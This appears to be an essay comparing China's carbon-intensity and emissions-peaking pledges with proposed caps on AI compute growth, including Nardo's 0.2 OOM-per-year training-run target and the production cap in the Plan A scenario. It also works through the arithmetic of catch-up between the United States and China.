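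The United States was the richest large economy when it set an intensity target in 2002, and China was still poor when it set one in 2009, so being behind economically does not explain the choice. Both governments expected emissions to keep growing and did not want to promise otherwise. A leading AI power that expected to keep building data centers might also find an intensity target attractive.

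The form of a target may matter little by itself. Ellerman and Sue Wing saw no reason to think that it would produce a binding agreement among countries "unwilling to undertake meaningful abatement". But an intensity target can remove one obstacle, the fear that unexpected growth will make a promise unaffordable.

### What China's intensity targets delivered

China beat its first international target, which was to cut carbon intensity by 40% to 45% between 2005 and 2020. Myllyvirta calculates that after a fall of about 12% in 2021–2025, China would need a further 23% cut by 2030 to bring intensity 65% below its 2005 level. These figures imply that intensity in 2020 was about 48% below its 2005 level. The table uses the same method to fill in the decade from 2011.

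| Period | Target for the fall in carbon intensity | Result | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | none | 21% | 4.6% |
| 2011–2020 | 17%, then 18% (32% combined) | about 34% | 4.1% |
| 2021–2025, old method | 18% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| 2021–2025, new official method | 18% | 17.7% | 3.8% |

The target for 2021–2025 looked easy when the government set it. Analysts told Carbon Brief at the time that they expected carbon intensity to fall by 20% or more, according to Patel. By September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, had admitted that the country had fallen behind, and blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions.

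The figures imply that GDP rose by about 30% over the five years, or a little over 5% a year, so slow growth does not explain the miss. With that growth, an 18% cut in intensity would have allowed emissions to rise by about 7%, but they rose by 14% as measured by the old method. The growth was unusually energy-intensive, as manufacturing, coal power and the chemical industry expanded during and after the "zero-Covid" period. An intensity target automatically allows more emissions when GDP is higher than expected, but not when each unit of GDP takes more energy than expected.

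In early 2026 the government reported a fall of 17.7%, just short of the target. Until then, outside researchers could reproduce the official figures from published data on GDP and fuel use. The government seems to have changed its measure, according to Myllyvirta (2026) in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*. The old measure counted all fossil fuels, including the coal and oil that chemical plants use as raw material, but left out the carbon dioxide that cement-making and other industrial processes release directly. The new measure includes these process emissions and appears to exclude fuels used as raw material. In the only official description, a footnote, the National Bureau of Statistics of China says the figure covers "energy activities and industrial production".

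Both changes improved the result. Cement output fell 30% over the five years as the property market slumped, so including cement made emissions appear to grow more slowly. The use of fossil fuels as raw material grew from 7% to 13% of all fossil fuel consumption, so excluding it had the same effect.

These changes explain only part of the revision. The old figures imply that emissions rose by 1,430 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025, and the new ones imply 690 million. Myllyvirta estimates that accounting for lower cement emissions, carbon stored in products such as plastics, and smaller adjustments reduces the old figure to 1,070 million, which leaves about 380 million tonnes unexplained. The new measure may omit some sources on purpose, or officials may be failing to record some emissions. Myllyvirta suspects gaps in the chemical industry's reporting, because China's inventories show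 the industry's process emissions growing by only 13% between 2018 and 2021, while its use of fuels as raw material grew by 29%.

Three specialists from the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress defend the change in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They argue that the wider measure puts cement, steel and chemical processes under a binding target for the first time, and that any rebound in cement would now count against local governments. They also warn that estimates calculated from intensity and GDP are uncertain, because statisticians revise GDP and publish little about process emissions. But they accept that the old method would have given a fall of only 13% to 15%. Dialogue Earth's own count from the annual statistics was 13%.

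The defense works better for future targets than for the one that had just expired. Counting cement in a 2030 target makes sense if the 2025 starting level counts it too, but there is much less sense in judging a target set in 2021 by a method introduced in 2026. All the outside estimates, including the one from the change's defenders, show that China missed the 2021 target as analysts had understood it. The government had also redefined energy intensity a few years earlier. A ratio rule for compute would be open to the same revision unless the parties fixed the definitions of both quantities in advance.

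The accounting matters even more for the international pledge to cut intensity by over 65% from 2005 to 2030. By the old method, China needs the further 23% cut. Myllyvirta calculates that emissions would then have to fall by about 2% from their 2025 level if the economy grows by 5% a year, or by about 6% if it grows by 4.2%. The current plan's 17% cut would leave intensity only about 62% below its 2005 level. If the official 17.7% cut is instead applied to the 2020 level, a further 17% brings the total to just under 65%, and emissions can rise in the meantime. This calculation is approximate because it joins an old series to a new one, but it suggests that the plan comes close to meeting the pledge on the government's own figures.

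The specialists reply that the five-year plan's indicator won't determine whether China has met its pledge to the UN, because China reports progress on that pledge from national emissions inventories. If so, the result won't be known until some years after 2030, since the inventories lag by several years and the latest covers 2021. China's next report to the UN, due by the end of 2026, should include more detail about the new method.

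### How much would have happened anyway?

Carbon intensity tends to fall in a growing economy even without a climate target, as factories become more efficient and services take a larger share of GDP. Zhang Shuwei, an economist at the Draworld Environment Research Center in Beijing, describes a "dilution effect", in which intensity falls because GDP grows, not because the country burns less fuel.

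China's carbon intensity fell fastest in the table in 2006–2010, before the country had a carbon-intensity target. That 21% fall was about half of the cut China promised for 2020, and most of those five years had already passed when Wen presented the promise in Copenhagen. To reach the promised 40% to 45%, intensity had to fall by only 2.7% to 3.6% a year after 2010, well below the 2006–2010 rate. This gives some support to the critics who called the promise business as usual.

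However, China already had its energy-intensity target before 2010, and cutting energy use also cuts carbon, so that period is an imperfect comparison. Carbon intensity might have fallen less without that target, and the later carbon targets may have helped sustain the decline. No one can observe what China would have done without any of these targets, so their effect up to 2020 remains uncertain.

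The target's effect is easier to judge from 2021 to 2025, when the trend worsened and the target became hard to meet. The official midway review of the plan recorded the shortfall, yet Myllyvirta finds "no discernible effort to close the gap". The government set an annual intensity target for 2024 that was too weak to make up the shortfall, and set none for 2025. Some of the improvement that did occur came from the property slump rather than climate policy. The binding target had little visible effect in the one period when meeting it would have required the government to change course.

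Clean energy has probably done more than the intensity targets to reduce carbon per unit of GDP. China has exceeded all its past wind and solar targets by a wide margin, and in 2024 it added 360 gigawatts of capacity, against a current goal of about 200 a year. These additions owe much to industrial policy and to provinces and state companies that built far more than Beijing asked for. Myllyvirta calculates that adding 250 to 350 gigawatts a year until 2030 would meet even the original 65% pledge if energy demand grows by no more than 2.5% to 3% a year, but demand grew by 4.1% a year between 2019 and 2024.

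## How a peaking pledge works, and the incentive to build before the peak

China's other long-standing pledge, that its emissions will peak, applies to total emissions, so faster economic growth does not loosen it as it would an intensity target. How much the pledge restricts emissions depends on what the government specifies. A complete pledge would set the year emissions stop rising, the maximum level they may reach, and how far they must fall afterwards. Until 2025, China had set only the year, apart from a goal of carbon neutrality before 2060.

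A peaking date does not limit total emissions, even if the pledge also includes a percentage cut from the peak. Suppose a country emits 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is close to China's level. It promises to peak within five years and to be 10% below the peak after ten. The table shows three ways to keep that promise, in billions of tonnes, if emissions fall in a straight line after the peak.

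| Growth before the peak | Emissions at the peak | Emissions in year ten | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 10.8 | 113 |
| 2% a year for five years | 13.2 | 11.9 | 126 |
| 4% a year for five years | 14.6 | 13.1 | 136 |

If emissions grow by 2% a year before the peak, the 10% cut returns them almost to their starting level. If they grow by 4%, they are still more than 9% above that level after the cut. The last column matters most for the climate. Growing by 2% a year before the peak adds about 13 billion tonnes over the decade, which is more than a year of emissions at the starting rate.

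Even the date of the peak is open to interpretation. Myllyvirta pointed out in December 2025 that China had never defined "peaking", which could mean a plateau, a certain reduction from the highest level, or just having policies that constrain emissions. Wang Jinnan and Yan Gang (2021), of the environment ministry's planning institute, offered a stricter definition, in which annual emissions reach a historic high, plateau and then go into sustained decline. Under that definition, nobody can confirm a peak until years after it happens.

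China's promises on coal show why the wording of a pledge matters. In 2021 Xi said that China would "gradually reduce" coal consumption during 2026–2030. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that it will promote a peak, and Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, reports that the target is now for coal consumption to "enter a plateau". Unlike a promised reduction, a promised peak allows consumption to end the period above its starting level, if it grows more in the early years than it falls in the later ones.

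### The incentive to build first

When a government measures its later cuts from the peak, a higher peak makes those cuts easier. Under a promise to cut emissions to 10% below the peak, each extra tonne emitted in the peak year raises the later allowance by 0.9 tonnes. If the government had instead promised a fixed level of emissions, it would later have to cut the whole extra tonne.

Provinces and companies have more reason than the national government to build before the peak. If they expect strict controls afterward, and expect regulators to base each one's limit on its existing emissions, they benefit from building early. A steelworks or coal plant also lasts for decades, and once it is running, its owners, lenders and workers will resist closing it. The Chinese term for rushing to build before the peak translates as "storming the peak", and according to Myllyvirta, people have warned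 of it since Xi announced the current peaking target in 2020. A deferred peak for AI compute would create a similar reason to stockpile chips.

Companies appeared to start storming the peak within months of Xi's announcement. In the first half of 2021, they announced 43 new coal-fired power units and 18 blast furnace projects. CREA's *China's power & steel firms continue to invest in coal* (2021) estimated that these would emit 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if built, about as much as the Netherlands.

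Central inspectors then visited five provincial-level regions and criticized all five for projects with high energy use and high emissions. China Daily's *High-carbon projects in inspectors' sights* (2021) reports that in Guangxi, where the inspectors saw a "strong impulse" to launch such projects, two cities had raced to bring in a steel project. Anyang, a city in Henan, had 10.2 million tons a year of coking capacity in operation or under construction, far more than local steelmakers needed. A cement plant in Jiangxi had started production without passing its energy conservation tests.

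In August 2021 the national planning agency also said that some areas had "blindly" expanded energy-intensive projects and had built some before getting approval, according to Xie's *China has carbon neutral goals*. *China's State Planner Guides Local Gov'ts to Meet Carbon Neutrality Targets* (Xu, 2021) reported that the agency announced it would cut more than 350 projects, equivalent to 270 million tons of coal. The agency also warned nine provinces that were far off their energy targets. CCICED, which advises the Chinese government on the environment, says these provinces had to suspend new high-emission projects for the rest of the year, except those in key national plans.

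A second round of inspections late in the year produced similar findings in five more provinces. In Yunfu, a city in Guangdong, 16 projects planned or under construction would have needed more than half as much energy as the whole city was using, according to China Daily's *Over-enthusiasm responsible for high-energy consumption projects* (2021).

The warnings seem to have had some effect. In December 2021 the environment ministry estimated that the number of high-emission projects going through environmental assessment had fallen by 30% that year (Hou, 2021, *30% cut expected in new high-emission projects*). That count would miss any project that went ahead without an assessment, a practice the agency had complained about.

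### The surge in coal power

Approvals of coal power, by contrast, sped up in early 2022. *Peking Emissions* (Shi, 2023) reports 8.63 gigawatts approved in the first quarter, compared with 18.55 gigawatts in all of 2021. A permitting boom followed in 2022 and 2023, and by 2024 construction had reached its highest level in a decade, according to Climate Action Tracker (2025). At the end of 2024, 325 gigawatts were under construction or had permits, and provinces permitted another 42 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2025.

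These plants are now opening. Power companies started up 30 gigawatts of new coal capacity in the first half of 2026, the most since 2016, and retired less than 3 gigawatts. Another 204 gigawatts were under construction. Researchers at China Energy Investment Corporation, the country's second-largest coal-power operator, project that capacity could grow by 300 gigawatts between the end of 2024 and 2030 and then stay level for ten years.

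A build-up until 2030 followed by a plateau is consistent with storming the peak, but the timing suggests another main cause. *What does China's coal push mean for its climate goals?* (You, 2022) describes how widespread power shortages hit China in the second half of 2021, after which the leadership repeatedly stressed energy security. Coal plant approvals accelerated after the shortages, more than a year after Xi's pledge. Hu Min, who runs a policy consultancy in Beijing, told Shi that coal plants had long been unprofitable and were being approved for political and energy security reasons.

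The timing of the industrial projects of early 2021 is consistent with a response to the pledge, but the projects also continued an older pattern of investment. Downie (2021) explains in *Gatekeepers of the Transition* that GDP had for decades been the most prominent target in officials' evaluations, which encouraged provinces to favor heavy investment. In Inner Mongolia, energy use per unit of GDP rose by 1.5% between 2015 and 2019, while the national figure fell by 21.7%. The inspectors who criticized Guangxi blamed officials' "hazy understanding" of the kind of growth Beijing wanted, not a plan to secure a higher baseline. Stimulus spending after the first Covid lockdowns also encouraged heavy investment.

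The evidence shows a build-up before the peak, but not that the pledge caused most of it. The pledge left the build-up legal internationally, so Beijing could stop it only with domestic tools such as inspections, energy quotas and the intensity target. Dimitri de Boer of the environmental law charity ClientEarth told Shi that the intensity target would force emissions to flatten by 2025, because the steep rise in 2021 had used up much of the increase the target allowed. But China missed the target under the original counting method.

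### Emissions levelled off anyway

If provinces and companies had succeeded in raising their emissions ahead of the peak, total emissions should have kept climbing towards 2030. They did rise fast at first. Myllyvirta (2021), in *China's CO2 emissions see first quarterly fall since post-lockdown surge*, reports that emissions in the first half of 2021 were about 9% higher than a year earlier, though the earlier period included months of lockdown, and that they fell by 0.5% in the third quarter. But since March 2024 emissions have been roughly flat or falling.

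| Period | Change in carbon dioxide emissions from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2024 | +0.8% |
| 2025 | −0.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −3.1% |

The 2024 figure comes from Reuters' *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds* and reflects growth at the very start of that year. The latest figure, a 0.5% fall over the first nine months of 2026, comes from Myllyvirta (2026), *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*. The same analyst estimated all five figures from official and commercial data. The Global Carbon Budget's estimates differ, so the year of the peak is in dispute, if emissions have peaked.

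Clean power did the most to stop emissions from growing. In the third quarter of 2026, solar, wind and nuclear plants generated 110 terawatt-hours more than a year earlier, over twice the increase in electricity demand, and coal-fired generation fell by 3.3%. Construction also shrank, which reduced emissions from cement and steel. The coal-to-chemicals industry, which had been adding emissions throughout the plateau, grew more slowly as coal became more expensive.

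Oil was the new factor in 2026, when the war on Iran disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Prices rose, and China's oil consumption fell by about 9% in the second quarter. Electric vehicles made it easier to use less oil, as they reached 67% of car sales in September and owners drove existing ones more. But Myllyvirta calculates that their growing use explains only about a third of the fall in oil consumption in the first half of the year. Much of the rest came from changes in behavior and slower growth in chemical production, some of which could reverse if oil becomes cheap again.

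The new coal plants have not raised emissions in proportion to their number, because each plant runs for fewer hours, but they may still be slowing the decline. Emissions rose in early 2026 because the grid left a growing amount of available wind and solar power unused, and because winds were poor. Grid operators fix coal plants' prices months in advance and pay them to be available, so the plants have little reason to reduce output when the sun shines. Myllyvirta finds that the new coal plants have made the problem worse. A build-up before the peak can therefore make the later decline harder even if total emissions never surge.

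### What the pledge contributed

The best evidence that the peaking pledge had an effect comes from the provinces. Officials in Inner Mongolia told reporters in 2021 that they had expected emissions there to peak around 2035 and would now aim for before 2030. In Shaanxi, the peaking and neutrality pledges helped force the suspension of a $20 billion coal-chemicals plant. Downie also credits the neutrality pledge with stricter enforcement in Tangshan, which made 13.5% of China's steel in 2020 and where authorities restricted production for several months. Local air pollution and an anti-corruption campaign in Inner Mongolia's coal industry had already created some of this pressure, so the pledges mostly strengthened existing controls.

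The pledge probably mattered less for the national total. Emissions levelled off about six years before the deadline, when the pledge still allowed any amount of growth. A property slump and an oil shock would have reduced emissions without it. The pledge's effect on the clean-energy boom is harder to judge. Hu Min says the pledges triggered a government-wide response of "targets, planning, projects, funding", and some of the wind and solar investment may be a result. But industrial policy and falling costs gave provinces good reasons to build anyway.

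The government's recent choices also suggest that something other than the pledge is holding emissions down. While emissions were flat, Beijing weakened its promise on coal and set an intensity target that lets total emissions rise.

### A cut from an unstated peak

The 2035 pledge to cut emissions 7% to 10% from their peak adds a target for after the peak but still does not state how high the peak can be. Climate Action Tracker's *China* estimates that the country emitted 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, excluding land use and forests, and that this may be the peak. If so, the pledge would allow 14.0 to 14.5 billion tonnes in 2035. If emissions instead rose another 5% before peaking, it would allow 14.7 to 15.2 billion. At the upper end of that range, China could keep its pledge with emissions only about 2% below those of 2025.

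The E3G think tank, quoted in Carbon Brief's *What does China's new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action?* (2025), says that the missing base year could give local authorities a "free pass to increase emissions until 2030". Total emissions have not risen so far. It is also uncertain whether meeting the pledge will require more than existing policies. Climate Action Tracker now expects those policies to bring emissions 5% below the peak by 2035 in its conservative scenario, which would fall short of the pledge, and about 23% below in its optimistic scenario.

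Outsiders cannot say with confidence how many tonnes of emissions the pledge allows. Climate Action Tracker has raised its estimate for 2035 from 13.7 to 14.4 billion tonnes, although China has not changed the pledge. The two estimates use different methods and data, but no estimate would be needed if the pledge stated an emissions level. China will determine the peak year from its own national inventories, which it can revise. Because the target is for net emissions, growth in the carbon that forests absorb also counts towards it.

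The simplest fix is to state a maximum level. China could promise, for example, that its greenhouse gas emissions will never exceed 16 billion tonnes a year. That would leave some room for unexpected growth and still rule out a much higher peak. China would still have an incentive to build early below the ceiling, especially if later cuts were still measured from the actual peak.

A fixed base year would remove more of the incentive to build before the peak. In the earlier example, a promise to cut emissions by 10% from the starting level allows 10.8 billion tonnes in year ten, however high emissions climb in between. Every tonne of growth makes that target harder to meet. The base year has to be in the past when the government announces the target, since a future base year would create the same incentive to raise emissions before it.

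A cumulative budget limits total emissions over a whole period. If the country in the example had a budget of 120 billion tonnes for ten years and let emissions grow by 2% a year for the first five, it would use almost 64 billion in those years. It would then have to average about 11.3 billion a year for the remaining five, which is below its starting rate. This form fits carbon dioxide best, because warming depends on the accumulated amount. But a government could use most of the budget early and leave the cuts to its successors. Climate Action Tracker asks governments to state an absolute level for each year, excluding forests, which would reveal such a delay in time to correct it.

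Domestic rules can also limit the build-up directly. Under the 2026–2030 plan, developers of new high-emission industrial projects must first secure emission cuts elsewhere that at least match each project's emissions. Myllyvirta and Schäpe, in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, propose also halting approvals of new coal plants. Dual control of carbon could eventually cap each province's total emissions. But officials are still building that system in the years before the peak, and until it works, provinces that expect strict limits later have a reason to expand first.

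## Capping the growth rate of compute

A growth-rate cap lets compute rise every year but limits how fast. Unlike an intensity target, it does not depend on GDP, and it does not set a date for growth to end as a peaking pledge does. The most detailed published versions are a 2023 essay that proposes capping the size of single training runs and a 2026 scenario in which governments cap the production of chips and robots.

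### The 0.2 OOMs a year target

Nardo (2023) proposed in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. This equals 58% a year, a doubling every 18 months, or a hundredfold increase every decade. At the time, the largest runs were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a factor of 3.2. Runs growing at that pace become 100,000 times larger in ten years, an increase that would take 25 years under the target.

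The largest run allowed in year Y, in operations, is

10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022))

| Year | Largest permitted training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2024 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2029 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2037 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 2050 | 4.0 × 10^29 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the essay, after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations, about 18 times the limit for 2023. Under the limit, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release it. Nardo accepted that the target would work as a moratorium on anything larger than GPT-4 until then.

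The schedule restricts individual models but not the total stock of chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak rate would need less than two days to finish the largest training run permitted in 2026. OpenAI held 17 times that many chips at the end of 2025.

Nardo fixed the starting level at January 1, 2022, more than a year before the essay, so that nobody could gain by stalling. If the schedule had started from the actual level when an agreement was reached, each year of delay would have doubled every later limit, because training runs were growing 0.3 OOM a year faster than the target allowed. China's 2035 climate pledge has this weakness, since its cuts start from a peak that could still rise. But a past baseline becomes harder to use the longer governments wait. A government that adopted the schedule today would have to hold developers to less compute than OpenAI used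 for GPT-4. Negotiators would probably choose a later baseline, and developers who expected that would again have a reason to stall.

The limit's effect also depends on how regulators measure a training run. Nardo suggested an "effective training footprint", which counts the operations used to train a model plus those used to train any earlier model it builds on. If developers combine several models into one system, its footprint is the sum of theirs. These rules make it harder to evade the limit by splitting a run into parts. If a major algorithmic innovation cuts the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the footprint of models that use it rises by the same factor, so the target limits effective compute.

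The cap is much stricter than it sounds if it counts algorithmic improvements. By one estimate, better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, which adds 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, twice the permitted growth. If regulators counted all of that improvement, developers would have to cut the physical compute used in their largest runs by about 37% a year. Nardo's wording of the target doesn't specify how to measure compute, so governments could also choose a looser version that counts only physical operations.

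Nardo wanted a numerical target that people with different reasons and different policies could all support, so the essay offers no single justification for it and no policy for reaching it. He modeled the target on the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming below 2°C. The comparison is imperfect because the compute schedule, unlike the 2°C goal, has no final level, and by 2050 it would permit runs about 400,000 times as large as in 2022.

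The 0.2 figure came from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and matches the growth of training runs before AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose success in 2012 started the current deep learning boom. Nardo's main economic argument is that societies need five to ten years to adjust to a shock the size of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little extra benefit, and people could meanwhile find more uses for existing models. The essay gives no source for the five-to-ten-year estimate, and a company with a profitable new model would surely dispute it.

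More recent figures for actual growth are higher. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* opens with the question of whether compute will keep growing fivefold a year. That is 0.7 OOM a year, three and a half times the target rate. The total computing power of chips sold worldwide has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if developers devote more of their chips to one model or train it for longer, but not forever.

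The standard objection to a cap like this is that it creates a compute overhang. If hardware improves faster than the cap rises, the gap widens between the largest run a company could do and the largest it is allowed to do. Nardo replied that the target growth rate is faster than hardware progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, or 41% a year, and computing per unit of energy has doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000.

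The reply holds for a single chip, but companies also buy more chips. If the total stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and the permitted run grows by 58% a year, then over five years the stock grows almost ten times as much as the permitted run. A cap on total production would avoid this gap because it would restrict the number of chips.

### The production cap in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a July 2026 scenario in which governments adopt such a cap. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like this happens, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with its head, Daniel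 Kokotajlo.

The slowdown in Plan A comes mainly from measures other than the production cap. The two countries move almost all AI chips into data centers that the other side can audit, and they agree on a ceiling for how capable AI models may be. They raise the ceiling "at the same rate at the same time", as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI is about as good as the best human experts. The blogger who wrote that explanation also wrote parts of the scenario.

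The number of AI systems and robots keeps growing, and by the early 2030s they do much of the work of building new ones. Governments begin to fear that such fast growth will destabilize their societies and the balance of power. They confine AI-run industry to special economic zones under international monitoring, cap its output of chips and robots, and make companies buy tradable permits. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this cap is not one of the plan's core principles.

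The scenario caps the growth of total robot and compute production at fourfold a year. Kokotajlo said in the interview that governments limit growth to "about one doubling a year", but that figure is the resulting growth of the whole economy. The conversation was about GDP at that point, and the podcast's summary gives GDP growth of about 85% in 2032–33, just short of a doubling. GDP presumably grows more slowly than robot and compute production because it also depends on energy, materials and land.

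Fourfold annual growth is 0.6 OOM a year, three times the rate in Nardo's target, and it applies to total production, while Nardo's target applies to the largest single run. Over five years, production would grow about 1,000-fold, while Nardo's target would allow the largest run to grow 10-fold. Each year's output would be three times all previous output combined, so about three quarters of all chips would be less than a year old.

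The cap also allows faster growth than the current trend, in which worldwide chip sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. In the scenario, the American allocation for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. The United States had roughly 11 million at the start of 2026, if it held 72% of the world's stock, as Epoch AI estimates. If the allocation refers to the total stock, the American stock would have to grow by an average factor of 2.4 to 2.8 a year to reach it, which is close to today's pace. Plan A's cap would prevent a later acceleration, but it wouldn't slow the current growth in chips.

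The number of robots would have to grow much faster. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, 30 times actual output. The American allocation is 160 times that limit, although it may include other kinds of robots.

Permits in the scenario cost on the order of $200,000 per robot. If each of the 80 million robots needed one permit at that price, the total would be $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American. Governments distribute the revenue to their citizens, most of whom no longer have paid work.

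Permits are worth this much only if companies want to build far more than the cap allows. Christoph recounts that regulators issued too many permits in the early years of Europe's carbon market and the price crashed. Critics declared the market a failure before regulators tightened the cap. A fourfold cap on chips introduced now would have the same problem, because production is growing more slowly than that without any cap.

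Consumer computers are a possible loophole. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests watching whether production of consumer hardware is on track to roughly double from its current level. If so, governments might require permits for consumer hardware too, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so nobody can train AI on them, or both.

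*AI 2040* allows compute to grow because it favors improving AI through more chips over improving it through better algorithms. The two countries could destroy the chips built since the agreement began if it collapsed, but nobody can take back a published algorithm. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one person who worked on the scenario argues for the opposite approach, "Plan A*", in which algorithms keep improving and governments heavily restrict the supply of compute.

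Compute permits can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), an academic proposal, would use them to reduce the amount of computation used to run AI models. The aim is to cut emissions and let universities and small companies earn money from efficiency.

### Dividing the cap between countries

Governments would probably find it harder to agree on how to divide the cap than on its size. They could base each country's share on the compute it already has, as a growth-rate cap does by default, or on its population.

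The United States leads in chips and China leads in robots, so each government would favor one formula for chips and a different one for robots. Allocations based on existing stocks would preserve both leads. Allocations by population would give China about four times as many of each as the United States, which would end the American lead in chips but might shrink China's lead in robots. The two governments could trade concessions on chips for concessions on robots, but it is not obvious where they would settle. They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

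The scenario does rebalance the countries' shares of robots, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. It gives much less detail on how governments would settle a dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A describes in detail how the two countries could inspect and destroy each other's chips but includes no procedure for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until one gives way. A member of the scenario's team replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal.

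The lack of a procedure would be a serious problem for a production cap. Allocations could look unfair within a few years if a new type of chip did more work per unit or one country didn't use its share. With production quadrupling each year, even a short dispute would affect more chips than the world had ever made.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether companies can sell permits across borders. If they can, American companies could buy up Chinese permits, and an allocation meant to help China catch up might not.

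### How long catching up would take

Suppose the leading country holds 100 units of compute and the trailing country holds 20. The actual ratio between the United States and China is higher, between seven and nine to one. The table shows what happens if both countries grow their compute by 58% a year, and if the trailing country is instead allowed to double its compute each year.

| Year | Leader, growing 58% | Trailing country, growing 58% | Gap | Trailing country, doubling | Gap |
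|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 158 | 32 | 127 | 40 | 118 |
| 3 | 398 | 80 | 318 | 160 | 238 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 640 | 360 |
| 7 | 2,512 | 502 | 2,010 | 2,560 | −48 |

Under a common cap, the ratio stays at five to one, and the gap grows tenfold in five years, from 80 units to 800. If the trailing country may instead double its compute each year, it catches up after about seven years, when both countries hold around 2,400 units. The gap in units still widens for most of the first five years, so the Chinese government would have to trust the arrangement for a long time before that gap began to close.

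The time to parity follows from setting the two stocks equal. If the leader starts with R times as much compute, and each year the leader's stock grows by a factor a and the trailing country's by a larger factor b, they are level after

T = ln(R) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

In the example, R is 5, a is 1.58 and b is 2, which gives 6.9 years. The next table applies the formula to the wider gaps between the United States and China, again assuming that the leader grows by 58% a year.

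| Leader's initial advantage | Years to parity if the trailing country grows 75% a year | 100% a year | 150% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 16.2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 7 to 1 | 19.6 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| 9 to 1 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 4.8 |

The result depends heavily on the difference between the two rates. If the trailing country's compute grew 75% a year, it would need about two decades to close the present gap. At 150%, roughly the current worldwide growth in chip sales, it would need four to five years.

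Small differences in growth rates can also open a gap between countries that start out equal. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one, and fear of this outcome could start another arms race.

A common cap would put the trailing country further behind in time, even if the ratio between the two countries' compute stayed the same. At today's growth rate, a sevenfold gap amounts to a little over two years. If both countries slow to 58% a year, it amounts to more than four, which gives the leader twice as long to use its advantage before the other country reaches the leader's current level.

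A common cap on compute growth resembles China's climate targets in letting the total keep rising, but it preserves the leader's advantage. The climate targets appealed to China partly because they were unequal, with American emissions due to fall while China's could still grow. A common cap would hold both sides to the same growth rate. A cap would appeal to a trailing power only if it allowed that power to grow faster than the leader.

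This does not apply to Nardo's target, which sets the same maximum for every developer. A country whose largest runs are below the maximum may expand them at any rate until they reach it. China already has far more chips than it would need for the largest run permitted in 2026, so its developers could match the size of American runs, though not the number. Plan A's common ceiling on capability would similarly equalize models but still leave one country able to run many more copies.

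Washington would object to any arrangement that ended in parity for the same reasons Beijing would want one. Mowshowitz reports that several critics think China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that made American superiority permanent, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead.

A higher permitted growth rate also helps the trailing country only if it can obtain the chips. In the example, doubling its stock every year until it reached parity would leave it with about 120 times as many chips as it started with. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and American export controls limit what China can buy. The United States could agree to a generous growth rate and still keep its lead by withholding chips, so China would have reason to ask for access to chips too.

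## Compute ratios, deferred peaks and fixed ceilings

The closest equivalent of a carbon-intensity target would be a limit on AI chips per dollar of GDP. Carbon intensity usually falls as an economy grows, so China could promise a further fall and still emit more. Compute per unit of GDP, by contrast, is rising fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts growth in world output at a little under 3%. If a government applied the terms of China's current carbon target to compute, it would have to cut the ratio by 17% over five years. With GDP growth of 5% a year, its stock of chips could then grow by 6% in that time, whereas growth of 2.5-fold a year would increase the stock almost 100-fold.

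A direct copy of China's lenient climate target would therefore nearly freeze compute. A lenient version would have to let the ratio of compute to GDP rise. If the ratio rose by 50% a year and GDP by 5%, compute could grow by about 58% a year. GDP growth would have little effect on that limit, so the rule would amount to a cap on compute's growth rate.

### Chips per dollar of GDP

China sets its carbon-intensity targets relative to its own past levels, so nobody has to convert yuan into dollars. Compute rules could work the same way, with each country allowed the same percentage change in its ratio of compute to GDP, but that would largely preserve the American lead. A trailing power would prefer one ratio for every country, which would force negotiators to choose how to measure GDP.

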